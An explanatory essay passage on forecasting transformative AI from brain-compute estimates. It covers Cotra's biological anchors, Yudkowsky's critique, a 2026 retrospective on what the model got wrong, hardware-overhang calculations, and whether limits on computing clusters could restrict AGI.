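Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power for Ajeya Cotra, who used the figure in 2020 to forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The brain's FLOP/s gave her only the compute needed to run a model, and she needed a figure for the compute to train one. Epoch AI describes six methods she used to get from one to the other, which she called biological anchors.

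The simplest anchor treats childhood as training. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. Cotra thought this was far too low for a machine, because engineers' first designs are usually much less efficient than nature's and AI projects had already used nearly that much computation without transformative effects. She raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP. Another anchor adds up the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. For this, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that, on average, each computed as much as a nematode worm.

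She gave most weight to three anchors based on neural networks. These assume that the model performs about as many operations as a brain does to process the same amount of experience, and that it has as many parameters as a network of that size normally would. Results from existing networks then suggest how many training examples it needs:

operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples = training FLOP

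Cotra was most uncertain about the middle factor. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but it may take months to find out whether a business plan was any good. She called the delay before feedback the horizon and let it range from one second to 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

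| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, up to 10^6 seconds | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, up to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. For comparison, Google used about 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train PaLM, a leading language model of 2022.

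To get dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. From these assumptions she calculated an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

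Two years later she moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She now thought an AI could be transformative if it automated most AI research, because faster research would soon produce the other capabilities needed. Such a system could probably learn from coding tasks with short horizons. She had also found that her initial estimate of computing per dollar was nearly ten times too low.

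### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that calculations of this kind cannot predict when AGI will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they know almost nothing about the other two. He compared predicting the date from the brain's computation to predicting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, so knowing when computers will match the brain's operations should be no more informative.

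By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would perform 10^13 operations a second. Supercomputers were that fast by then, but human-level AI had not arrived. Yudkowsky thought that replacing the brain's speed with the computation done by evolution, or with the computation needed to train a brain-sized network, repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number. He expected such figures to be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and eventually find them.

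Defenders of the anchors can accept much of this and still use them to put a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route to such AI, so the limit is the date when that training becomes affordable. A cheaper method would only bring the date forward. The comparison with electricity doesn't refute this argument, because it shows that a machine could need a different amount of computing from the brain, not that it will need more. However, the upper limit holds only if a network of that size, trained in that way, would work, and we can't establish that from the brain.

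Yudkowsky also checked Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms improve against history. If it were right, he said, researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing as that system used. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

### What the model got wrong

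Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI's data put the figure at about 200%. Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's study of image recognition, then assumed slower progress than in that study because a transformative model would be a harder target. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

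The computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 Ajeya Cotra expected. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up its own development. Its median forecast was 2043, but when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it in 2025, the forecast became 2030.

Astral Codex Ten takes this as a partial vindication, since correcting one or two numbers makes the model agree with current opinion. AGI has not arrived, so the model can't yet be checked against the actual date. The article credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date, though it finds no sign so far of the new kind of AI he thought might lead to it. It also reports that the median barely changes if the only anchor kept is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. The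 article leaves open whether that was good design or luck.

If running a mind takes 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, training would take about a million times as much computation, by the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. That would push the date back by about 11 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, or about 6 years at 10.7 times a year. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate would therefore move the date by less than the error about algorithms did.

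Some forecasters now start from measurements of AI performance rather than from the brain. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its model still estimates how much effective compute this will take, but bases the estimate on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends the trend in those measurements directly. If task length doubles every 170 days, AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability after about four years. The author wasn't very confident in extending the trend that far.

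An advantage of these forecasts is that researchers can check them against new models within months. They rely on a guess about how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as human-level, instead of a guess about the brain. A score on self-contained programming tasks also may not measure everything a job requires.

### How many minds the existing chips could run

If the software arrives late, a great deal of hardware may already be available, which forecasters call a hardware overhang. Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million would buy when emulation first works. When neuroscience or scanning came last in his simulation, the number was most often below 1,000. It reached 10^16 in the most extreme futures, in which the brain turned out to be simple and computers had improved for decades. When hardware came last, there was no overhang, because the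 first emulation took the project's whole budget.

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, estimated how many human-level minds all the world's computers could run. She put their total speed at between 2×10^20 and 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s. If each mind needed 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the brain estimates she used, the computers could have run 200 to 1,500 minds, about as many people as a company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. Even if each mind needed only 3×10^13 FLOP/s, they could have run fewer than 100 million.

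Ten years later, two AI data centres could do as much. By the Epoch AI figures that ITPro cited in 2026, the largest two together perform about 2×10^21 FLOP/s:

2×10^21 ÷ 10^14 = 20 million minds

2×10^21 ÷ 10^18 = 2,000 minds

The world's total is higher, since this figure leaves out every other data centre. Minds that never slept would also work about four times as many hours a week as people with ordinary jobs.

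Memory limits make these numbers far smaller. The two data centres have the equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about 170,000 terabytes of memory. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, they could hold 1,700 minds rather than 20 million. The spiking network that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate needs 10^18 FLOP/s takes 8,000 terabytes, so only about 20 would fit. Copies of one program would need less memory if they shared the data they had in common.

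Training can create an overhang too, because a developer who has trained a model already owns the machines to run it. If a company uses 10^32 FLOP, the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, to train a model over 100 days, its computers must perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. If running the finished model takes 10^15 FLOP/s, those computers could run more than ten billion copies the day after training ends. If training takes only 6×10^22 FLOP, as it would for a mind that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and learns in 20 years, finishing in 100 days requires only 7×10^15 FLOP/s, enough to run about 70 copies.

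### Whether limits on large clusters would work

The brain estimates also matter to governments that might want to restrict AGI by controlling computers. Large clusters are fairly easy to find, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. If a human-level mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s, running one takes such a cluster, and a limit on clusters restricts both building and running AGI. If Byrnes is right that one gaming PC would probably be enough, the limit can't stop people from running a program that already exists. Millions of homes have gaming cards, and minds that each run on one card don't need fast connections to one another.

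A limit on clusters could still stop people from producing the program, if training takes far more computing than running. By most of Cotra's anchors, training would take at least 10^32 FLOP, which nobody could do in secret. But if the program leaked even once, anyone with a suitable card could run it. And if a machine could learn as efficiently as a person does, training would take only a thousand gaming cards, too few for the limit to cover. A limit low enough to cover them would also have banned the training of GPT-3 in 2020.

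Any fixed limit on training compute weakens over time as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, three years after a government capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, developers could do within the cap what would have taken 2×10^27 FLOP when it began. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would eventually reach the size of the training runs that universities and small companies use for ordinary work.

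Governments could instead control the factories that make advanced chips, which are few and cost billions of dollars each. That would slow the growth of the world's computing power but wouldn't remove the cards people already own. Limiting clusters would still be of some use even if one card could run a mind at human speed, because the owner of a large data centre could run millions of them. If an AGI needs 100 terabytes of memory, no gaming PC can run one at a useful speed, and limits on clusters would work much as they would if it needed 10^18 FLOP/s.
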